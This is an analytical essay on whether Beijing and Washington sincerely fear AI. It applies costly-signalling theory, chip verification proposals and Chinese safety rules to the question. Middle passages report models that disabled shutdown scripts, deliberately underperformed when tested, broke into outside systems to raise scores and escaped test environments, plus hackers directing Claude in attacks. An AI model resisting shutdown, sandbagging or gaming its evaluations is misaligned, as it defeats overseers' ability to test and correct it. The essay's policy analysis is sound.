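Let *t* be the probability each state assigns to the other being a security-seeker. In a single meeting, a security-seeker cooperates only if *t* is above one half. A second meeting makes it possible to build trust if α, the importance of the first meeting relative to the second, is in the right range.

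An exploiter that defects at once gains α, whatever the other side does. If it behaves well at first, it has a chance *t* of meeting a security-seeker, winning its trust and gaining 2 by cheating it in the second meeting. It will therefore defect at once, revealing its true nature, if α is at least 2*t*.

A security-seeker that cooperates in the first meeting expects to lose α(1 − 2*t*), because its partner may be an exploiter. But it also expects to gain 2*t* from mutual cooperation in the second meeting. It will take the risk if the gain is at least as large as the loss. For values of *t* below one half, the first meeting therefore separates the two kinds of state when

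2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If *t* is 30 per cent, the first issue must matter between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second. If *t* is 10 per cent, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd could say that a suitable gesture exists however little the two sides trust each other, because the range never quite closes. But diplomats cannot measure the importance of an issue precisely enough to stay within so narrow a range.

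Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd expected, but players cooperated much less often than his theory implies. Even the most credible gestures left them quite uncertain about their partners, and two security-seekers often ended up competing. Low trust at the start made cooperation much harder, though in theory the players only needed to begin with a smaller step. Their task was easier than any government's, since the experimenters had set the payoffs.

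Another limit of Kydd's game is that it divides states only by whether they would exploit a partner, while the official in the worked example wanted to know whether a state was afraid. Stalin feared the American bomb and would still have exploited a ban on it. What a government fears and whether it would keep an agreement therefore need separate evidence, because a gesture that proves one does not prove the other.

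### How leaders have read their rivals

In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Ole Holsti, another American political scientist, studied how one man, John Foster Dulles, interpreted the Soviet Union. He collected 434 documents containing Dulles's public statements about the country from 1953 to 1959 and broke them down into more than 3,500 judgements. He coded whether Dulles described Soviet policy as friendly or hostile, Soviet power as strong or weak, Soviet efforts as succeeding or failing, and the Soviet Union as good or bad.

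When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he usually thought the Soviet Union had become weaker or was failing. His general opinion of the country hardly changed. Holsti called this a model of "inherent bad faith", in which Dulles took a conciliatory act as a sign that his opponent was in trouble and that American pressure was therefore working.

A secretary of state has political reasons to sound stern in public, but Dulles reasoned the same way in private about the Soviet offer of May 1955. One man's statements still cannot show how most leaders think. Holsti's evidence shows that if Dulles was wrong about Soviet intentions, he was unlikely to find out, though Holsti did not try to establish whether he was wrong.

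For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and their own intelligence agencies assessed adversaries. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency, American assessments of the Soviet Union during Reagan's second term, and British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

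Yarhi-Milo used three cases to test competing explanations of how governments judge a rival's long-term intentions. One is that they watch for behaviour that requires a sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining an organisation with binding rules. Another is that they look at the rival's weapons. Yarhi-Milo's own explanation, which the evidence supported best, was that people pay attention to whatever fits their beliefs and their jobs.

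Political leaders relied on their own theories about the rival and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting its leaders. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler believing Hitler would keep his word. Leaders who began as hawks tended to dismiss even friendly acts that required real sacrifice as deception, or as moves made for economic or domestic reasons. Intelligence agencies paid more attention to military strength because they spent much of their time collecting information about it. Like Holsti, Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether these judgements were correct.

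If her findings carry over to AI, American intelligence analysts will count China's chips and data centres, while President Trump will trust the impression Xi Jinping made on him at their three meetings in 2026. Chip counts are good evidence of what China could do but not of what it fears. A Chinese decision to delay a model after a worrying safety test would be much more informative about fear, but the analysts and Trump could easily overlook it because it is neither a weapon nor a vivid personal encounter.

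### What would count as a costly signal in AI?

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to apply this theory to AI. It starts from four kinds of costly signal that the political scientist Kai Quek set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Two were Fearon's. The others were installment costs, which a government continues to bear for as long as it keeps its commitment, and reducible costs, which it bears at the start and may later recover.

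CSET suggested examples of each. A government could tie its hands by promising in public to test its models, or sink costs by building test facilities. It could pay in installments by letting others keep checking its AI systems and accounting for the chips in its data centres. Investing in models whose workings people can understand would be a reducible cost, because the investment might pay for itself.

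Some of these signals separate sincere governments from insincere ones better than others. Any country that wants reliable AI has a use for test facilities and for models its engineers can understand, so an insincere government might invest in them too. Chip accounting looks like a better signal, because a government that planned to race ahead in secret would have to give up the plan or risk exposure. Even a sincere government would take a risk by agreeing to it, since inspectors might learn its military and commercial secrets. CSET acknowledged this conflict between openness and security.

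The more recent *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is less hopeful. It examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that AI might change the balance of power so much that present behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour. If a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, an aggressive government would accept years of good behaviour and some damage to its reputation to get it. In Kydd's game, this is the case where the second meeting matters vastly more than the first, so α is close to zero and exploiters have good reason to behave well until then.

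The other difficulty Patell and Guest raise is that a president who is sincere about restraint may change his mind once domination becomes possible, or his successor may not share his view. They still think restraint could help, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that domination is possible or that the Americans would achieve it. A modest increase in the rival's confidence in American restraint might be enough to stop it from starting a preventive war.

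Their paper is about American promises, but the same doubts apply to Chinese ones. Brandon Yoder explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) why rising powers find it especially hard to reassure others. A state that expects to grow stronger has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. China is behind in frontier AI and catching up, so Americans can dismiss its present caution on these grounds. They could not fairly do so if China stayed restrained after catching up.

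Yoder also discusses cases where nobody can tell which issue motivates a friendly act. When Beijing discusses AI safety alongside trade, it may care about safety, or about export controls, tariffs or its standing with developing countries. If Beijing kept a safety measure in place after trade talks broke down, that would be better evidence that it cares about safety than a measure it announced during the talks.

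### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Governments owned the nuclear weapons of the Cold War, but companies build most frontier AI, and their interests may differ from those of the countries they work in. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, lists this among the main limits of the nuclear comparison. He adds that AI is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon, and that it affects the whole of society, so governments will struggle even to agree on which dangers to control first.

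Private ownership makes signals harder to interpret. If Anthropic delays a model at its own expense, that shows something about Anthropic but very little about the White House. Foreigners may not make that distinction. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Americans may make the same mistake about Chinese companies, though with somewhat better reason, since the Communist Party has more power over them than the US government has over American companies.

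The historian Niall Ferguson still thinks the Cold War is a useful guide. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. He believes calmer relations between the two governments would also relieve the pressure on the companies. But Brezhnev and Nixon could limit missiles because their governments owned them. An American president who promised to limit AI would need the power to make private companies comply, and Ferguson himself says Washington had deliberately chosen not to regulate them.

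AI's civilian uses also make sincerity harder to judge. A country that gives up a powerful AI model may lose a tool for medical research and a large part of its software industry, as well as the military capability it would lose by scrapping a missile. Even a sincere government therefore has another reason to refuse, so a refusal to slow down is weaker evidence of bad faith than a refusal to scrap missiles was.

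### Can anyone verify an AI agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors could not count and cap AI models as they once counted missiles, because anyone who has a finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them onto a drive and carry them out of the building.

But they also say that nobody can inspect GPU-hours, the number of hours AI chips run. Cloud companies already measure these to bill their customers. The hard part is getting a figure that a suspicious foreign government would believe.

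Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore start with the chips. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggested having each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it is working on. Developers would keep records of every large training run, and inspectors could check the snapshots against them. Inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory so that nobody could build a large secret stockpile.

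In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested, and the study covered only work that used thousands of advanced chips.

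As training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability, so a cap on chips that works one year may be useless a few years later. Distillation also lets a developer approach a stronger model's performance with much less computing power. China makes some of its own chips, so monitoring foreign chipmakers would not be enough. Inspectors could probably detect a very large new training run sooner than a smaller one, but would have little hope of finding every copy of an existing model.

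AI is probably harder to verify than the Krasnoyarsk radar but easier than the Soviet germ laboratories. Satellite images can show a huge data centre and its power supply, but not what the chips inside are doing. An agreement would therefore need inspectors or trusted devices on the site, and, as the INF negotiations showed, even a government that demands inspections may not want to receive them. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is a good reason not to trust an agreement made today on signatures alone, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible.

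Verification also makes a government's promises more informative. Suppose a state announces a pause in training. If states could easily continue in secret, an insincere state might be nearly as likely to make the announcement as a sincere one, say 50 per cent against 60. In the worked example, the announcement would then raise the chance that the state is sincere from 30 per cent to only 34. If good monitoring cut an insincere state's chance of making the announcement from 50 per cent to 10, the same announcement would raise the chance of sincerity from 30 per cent to 72.

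### Whose AI does the government fear?

An article summarised in *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), suggests that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than the common one with nuclear war. The reason given is that AI could cause uncertain and complicated disruptions to systems that the whole world depends on. The danger in nuclear war comes from an enemy who decides to attack, whereas nuclear winter, like a loss of control over AI, would also harm the country that caused it.

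A government that feared only its rival's AI would want to limit that AI while developing its own as fast as possible. One that also feared its own systems would have reason to test and sometimes delay them, even when no foreigner was watching. It might also share safety methods with its rival, because the harm from an accident in a foreign laboratory could spread. Cold War governments had some fears about their own weapons. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons so that its own officers could not use them without permission.

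This makes conduct at home especially useful evidence. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' domestic choices may affect their reputations abroad as much as their past foreign policy does. Domestic safety rules also avoid part of Kydd's problem. A government can test its own models for dangerous behaviour without first trusting its rival to do the same, although it may fall slightly behind if the tests delay a release.

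But governments have mixed motives for domestic rules too. A government might require companies to submit their models for review because it fears losing control of the models, or because it wants to censor what they write. Its tests would differ depending on the motive. A censor would check what a chatbot says about the country's leaders, while an official who feared loss of control would check whether the model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist being switched off, and would hold back a model that failed, even if it was profitable.

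## What does China's conduct show under those tests?

China's leaders may fear losing control of AI so much that they would accept slower growth for safety. They may want to slow the United States, or they may mainly want influence over international rules and relief from export controls. These motives can coexist, as Stalin's did, but each makes some acts more likely than others.

### The refusal of September 2026

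When Amodei called for a slowdown, Beijing complained of fear-mongering. Yet part of his plan was to limit companies in democratic countries, which would have slowed American companies but not Chinese ones. That part should have pleased a government that wanted to hold American laboratories back.

But Amodei's plan came with tighter chip controls, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* pointed out, and Chinese officials also had a tactical reason not to praise it. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Trump was telling Americans that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that China was happy about the opposition to data centres. Chinese praise would have helped him defeat the proposal, so an official in Beijing who secretly hoped for an American slowdown might still have criticised it or kept quiet.

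So the refusal is fairly likely under all three explanations. It is most likely if Beijing cared mainly about chips, because the plan directly threatened China's supply. The refusal counts only slightly against the slowdown charge.

The next day reporters asked the same foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about warnings from American AI researchers. This time he called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and mentioned a safety framework that Chinese authorities had just published, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). His two answers are consistent if the ministry accepts the danger but rejects Amodei's remedy. Neither answer commits China to anything, so a government with any of the three motives could have given both.

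### What Chinese developers have to test

Burdensome rules at home are harder to fake than diplomatic statements, but China's early AI rules are almost no evidence that its government fears runaway AI. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that over four years China has introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Regulators wrote the early rules to stop AI from disrupting the state's control of information, which the government would have wanted even if it had never worried about runaway AI.

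By the summer of 2026 that emphasis had not changed much. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Developers found the existing rules burdensome, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo, who also attended, was more impressed. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thought China's safety researchers now deserved serious attention. The accounts are compatible because Triolo was mostly describing researchers, while Graylin was describing the people who regulate and build the models.

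One of the main testing bodies is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Its safety benchmark has included topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which sound like tests for dangerous AI. But its results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of assessments and promised to issue certificates and publish results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026). Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register.

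Regulators have since begun to deal with loss of control more directly. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, reports that in May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

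These measures are better evidence of fear than the chatbot rules, because they do little to help censorship. They also burden Chinese companies but not American ones, which would be an odd choice for a government that mainly wanted to slow the United States. Still, an official who cared only about economic growth might have written much the same rules, since an agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business. The mandatory standard will be stronger evidence of fear if regulators use it to keep profitable models off the market.

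Beijing can impose burdensome rules on AI companies when it cares enough about an issue. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that China's rules for companion chatbots completely ban virtual partners for minors, though regulators dropped other requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. There is no public sign of a comparable ban on releasing a model that deceives its testers or tries to copy itself.

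### Three editions of a safety framework

The safety framework that Guo mentioned comes from TC260, a national committee that drafts cybersecurity and AI standards under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. The committee has published an edition every year since 2024. According to Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor cited in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), the 2024 edition concentrated on flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use, the 2025 edition added wider effects on jobs and ethics, and the 2026 edition focuses on agents and robots.

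The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework was not binding, though it might preview future standards and regulations. The regulator has been in no hurry to issue new binding laws and has used the yearly updates to keep its influence, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

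TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to improve itself and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. These examples closely resemble incidents with American models, including the o3 experiment that Dodge and Hochberg describe and the attack on Hugging Face, so a Chinese official could read the list as a warning about American AI.

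But TC260 is also frank about the risks of open-weight models, which Chinese developers promote. It says users may remove or weaken the models' safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. If the committee had only wanted to make American companies look dangerous, it could have left that out.

The same text also supports the less flattering explanations. TC260 calls promoting innovation its first priority. It lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among the risks inherent in AI, alongside models that deceive their testers. Some Chinese developers told Graylin that a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on safety tests. That may well be true, but the listing is easier to explain if the committee wanted chips than if it cared only about runaway AI.

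### Who publishes safety tests

Thorbecke (2026) reported in September, in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. She credits the figure to Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. It almost certainly comes from the group's annual report on the state of AI safety in China, which the group announced on 14 July 2026 in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

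The measure gives a company that published one result for one model the same credit as a company that reports on every release. It gives no credit to a company that published nothing, though that company may have run tests for the regulator and kept the results private.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is bleaker. It says that DeepSeek documented no safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model, and that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy. Zhipu had promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risk, so even the most specific Chinese promise of those years had apparently not led to a public policy. American companies do better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top places in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

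There are signs of improvement in China. Thorbecke, again citing Concordia, reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. In the autumn Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released a new model, GLM-5.3, in stages and that Kimi, a rival model, had new limits on offensive hacking. Either step could have driven away customers of the company that took it, so it would be better evidence than a speech, though evidence about the company and only indirectly about Beijing.

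The essay's argument about the government is harder to answer. Beijing already has the legal tools to make companies adopt safety policies, and Xi has said that AI must stay under human control. If he and his colleagues were very frightened, they would probably have used those tools by now. If they wanted to gain influence, get chips or slow the Americans, they would naturally leave their own companies alone.

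### An institute that represents China abroad

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which drew on dozens of interviews, found that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and also advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself.

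CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, with an address at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Singer and his co-authors thought these experts were genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions.

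That seems right. A frightened government would more likely have set up a laboratory with the power to examine models before release, while one that wanted a seat at international meetings needed only respected people to send. Triolo counters that China spreads such work across many institutions, as it does in semiconductors. He considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable evaluator. But the laboratory also builds its own models, and he found little public evidence that it could demand early access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's.

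Ties between experts and officials may be getting closer. In March 2026 a new TC260 working group on AI safety held its first meeting, with the Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, as chair. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists officials from a police research institute and a national centre for testing information security among the vice-chairs. Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. If the group's standards become binding, they will be better evidence of fear than CnAISDA's trips abroad.

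### Who hears the warnings

A government that exaggerates a danger to influence foreigners has less reason to repeat the warning at home. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, records where Chinese leaders and experts gave their warnings. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of a Pandora's box at Davos in January 2025, and Xi spoke about loss of control at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. All three were addressing international audiences, but MIRI was looking for signs that China would cooperate, so its selection would lean toward such statements.

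Chinese leaders have also passed up chances to warn foreigners about AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that official summaries of the main sessions at the 2025 World Internet Conference, which China hosts, barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. If China were running a determined campaign to frighten foreigners, it would have used the occasion.

TC260's 2026 framework is the best example of a warning at home. The committee released it at the opening of National Cybersecurity Publicity Week, a domestic event, and the framework's Chinese preface discusses self-improving AI. But the notice that reached a wider public, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions only general aims such as raising risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable, with nothing about models that deceive people or refuse to shut down. TC260 presumably had foreign readers in mind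 too, since it printed an English version in the same volume, ten days before Xi's meeting with Trump in Washington.

The state security minister's essay that month also appeared in a Chinese government outlet, as Outlook India reports, but the danger he described there came from American models. A Chinese official also risks nothing by repeating the official line on human control, whereas Malenkov contradicted party doctrine in his 1954 warning.

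### What Beijing asks for

At the Shanghai conference, Graylin also noted what Chinese people wanted from the United States. Their most common request was to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and offered to invest in AI infrastructure in America and in developing countries. He recorded no requests for slower American development. A government that wanted this would probably not say so, but the requests he did record would speed up China's development.

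Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks Beijing sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help China close the gap, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a gentler interpretation, that Beijing values AI talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it once valued climate talks. In both accounts, Beijing wants something other than an American slowdown.

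The people asking may still be worried about AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who accused Amodei of protecting Anthropic's advantage, had already written that AI's dangers were too large for any country to handle alone. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she proposed joint discussions on safety testing and better communication about serious incidents. She also worried that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

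### Distillation and espionage

Americans who distrust Beijing also point to theft and hacking. The Los Angeles Times reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the American security agencies' accusations of distillation groundless and said that many AI companies use the method. In November 2025, Anthropic said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had done most of the work. Beijing denies sponsoring hackers.

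If the accusations are accurate, they count mainly against China's trustworthiness. A country that fears a rival's technology has good reason to copy it and to spy on its owner. Stalin dreaded the American bomb, and Soviet spies stole its secrets. The accusations also count slightly against the idea that China fears losing control of AI. Someone who lets a model run most of an attack by itself is evidently not very worried about what it might do, and a distilled model may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards.

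They matter more for the terms of an agreement. A government that sponsors such hacking might also use inspections and exchanges of test methods to collect secrets. Distillation is weaker evidence about the state, because companies do it for commercial reasons, though Beijing could presumably stop them.

### Comparing the explanations

Each figure in this table is a rough judgement of how likely the act would be if the column's motive were China's main one. The order within a row matters more than the exact numbers.

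| What happened | Fear of losing control | Slowing the US | Influence or chip relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing criticised Amodei's plan, with its chip controls | 65% | 50% | 85% |
| TC260 warned about models that deceive or resist shutdown | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Officials began writing a mandatory standard for agents | 70% | 30% | 45% |
| Half the leading developers published no safety results | 30% | 75% | 75% |
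| China's safety association did no testing | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Chinese contacts asked mainly for delisting and chip access | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| A contractor's staff posted covertly against American data centres | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Chinese developers distilled American models, and hackers used Claude | 80% | 90% | 90% |

If the three motives are treated as equally likely at the start, multiplying the figures in each column gives a probability of about 77 per cent that Beijing mainly wanted influence or chip relief, against 14 per cent for the slowdown charge and 10 per cent for fear. The 77 per cent figure is too high because the rows are not independent. For instance, the developers' silence and the association's lack of a laboratory both reflect Beijing's reluctance to make companies submit to tests for catastrophic risk. Dropping the association from the table would lower the 77 per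 cent figure to 65 per cent.

Only the row on covert posts clearly favours the slowdown charge. Evidence that national leaders had ordered the posts would make that charge considerably stronger.

The low figure for fear applies only to leaders who fear AI enough to accept slower growth. Leaders who were moderately worried but cared more about growth would behave much like leaders who wanted influence or chips. They would warn about loss of control, write rules for agents and still hesitate to hold back a valuable model. The evidence therefore counts much more against strong fear than against moderate fear.

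### The American record under the same tests

A Chinese analyst who applied these tests to Washington would find little sign of fear either. Vance's 2025 speech in Paris against regulation and Trump's refusal to slow down both fit a government that felt ahead and wanted to stay there. Trump's refusal could also fit real fear combined with distrust of China, but he gave little sign of being afraid.

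Washington's agreement to talks is more interesting because it was a change. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* connects safety's return to the agenda in May 2026 with Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that changed people's expectations of frontier AI. A government that becomes more cautious after alarming new evidence looks more sincere than one that repeats the same warning every year. China deserves some credit for its new attention to agents for the same reason.

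But the American explanation for the talks would not reassure Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would discuss guardrails "because the Chinese are substantially behind us", though he added that their industry was very advanced (The Sun Daily, *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*, 2026). A suspicious Chinese official could conclude that the United States wanted rules while it was ahead, as Kennedy did in 1963.

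OhmyNews observes that the United States has no uniform federal rules for AI and relies on state laws and company policies instead. China's government therefore imposes more on its developers than Washington does, though the leading American companies publish more about safety than Chinese ones. If China's missing tests prove that its leaders are insincere, the same reasoning applies to the White House. A simpler explanation is that both governments put growth and competition first.

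### Acts that would separate the explanations

Beijing would reveal the most about its motives by giving the Shanghai AI Laboratory, or a more independent body, the power to examine any frontier model before release and block those that fail tests for deception or resistance to control. It could do this without a foreign partner. If that body then delayed a leading Chinese model, fear of AI would become a much more likely motive, because a government that wanted only influence or chips would gain little from the delay.

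Beijing would probably agree to some version of joint testing under any of the three explanations, so its agreement alone would not reveal much. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, without prompting, that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluations, similar to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Helping to write such a standard would give China influence. The terms Beijing sought would reveal more. If it wanted to slow the United States, it would want strict tests for American models and loose ones for its own. Sheehan adds that a method for detecting a dangerous ability can help someone build it, so a state looking for technology would press for those methods.

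Both governments would also need officials who could evaluate models and set thresholds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that without agencies able to do this, a leaders' agreement produces "a channel rather than a process".

Washington could make the talks a better test by refusing to discuss chips in them. Sheehan recommends this because he thinks a country that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also recommends excluding export controls from the talks. The explanation that Beijing is talking in order to win chip relief would become less likely if it kept sending technical experts after it was clear that no relief was on offer, and more likely if it lost interest.

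A Chinese report of an embarrassing AI incident would be stronger evidence. For example, an agent built by DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, might break into an American company's systems, and Beijing might tell Washington before anyone else had traced the break-in. The Soviet government, by contrast, concealed the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. But a government might also report such an accident to avoid retaliation, since, as Xiao worries, it could look like an attack. A prompt report of a dangerous failure that never left a Chinese laboratory would be better evidence that Beijing fears AI, because there would be no retaliation to avoid.

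Opening data centres to inspectors would be the best evidence that Beijing meant to keep an agreement, but a refusal would prove little. Graylin reports that Chinese developers still train most of their frontier models on advanced Nvidia-class chips, which they use through partners abroad. Inspectors who visited only sites in China would miss much of that training, and a full account of it would show Washington which suppliers to cut off. Even if Chinese leaders sincerely feared AI, they would probably refuse to give such an account unless the United States promised not to use it to cut off those suppliers.
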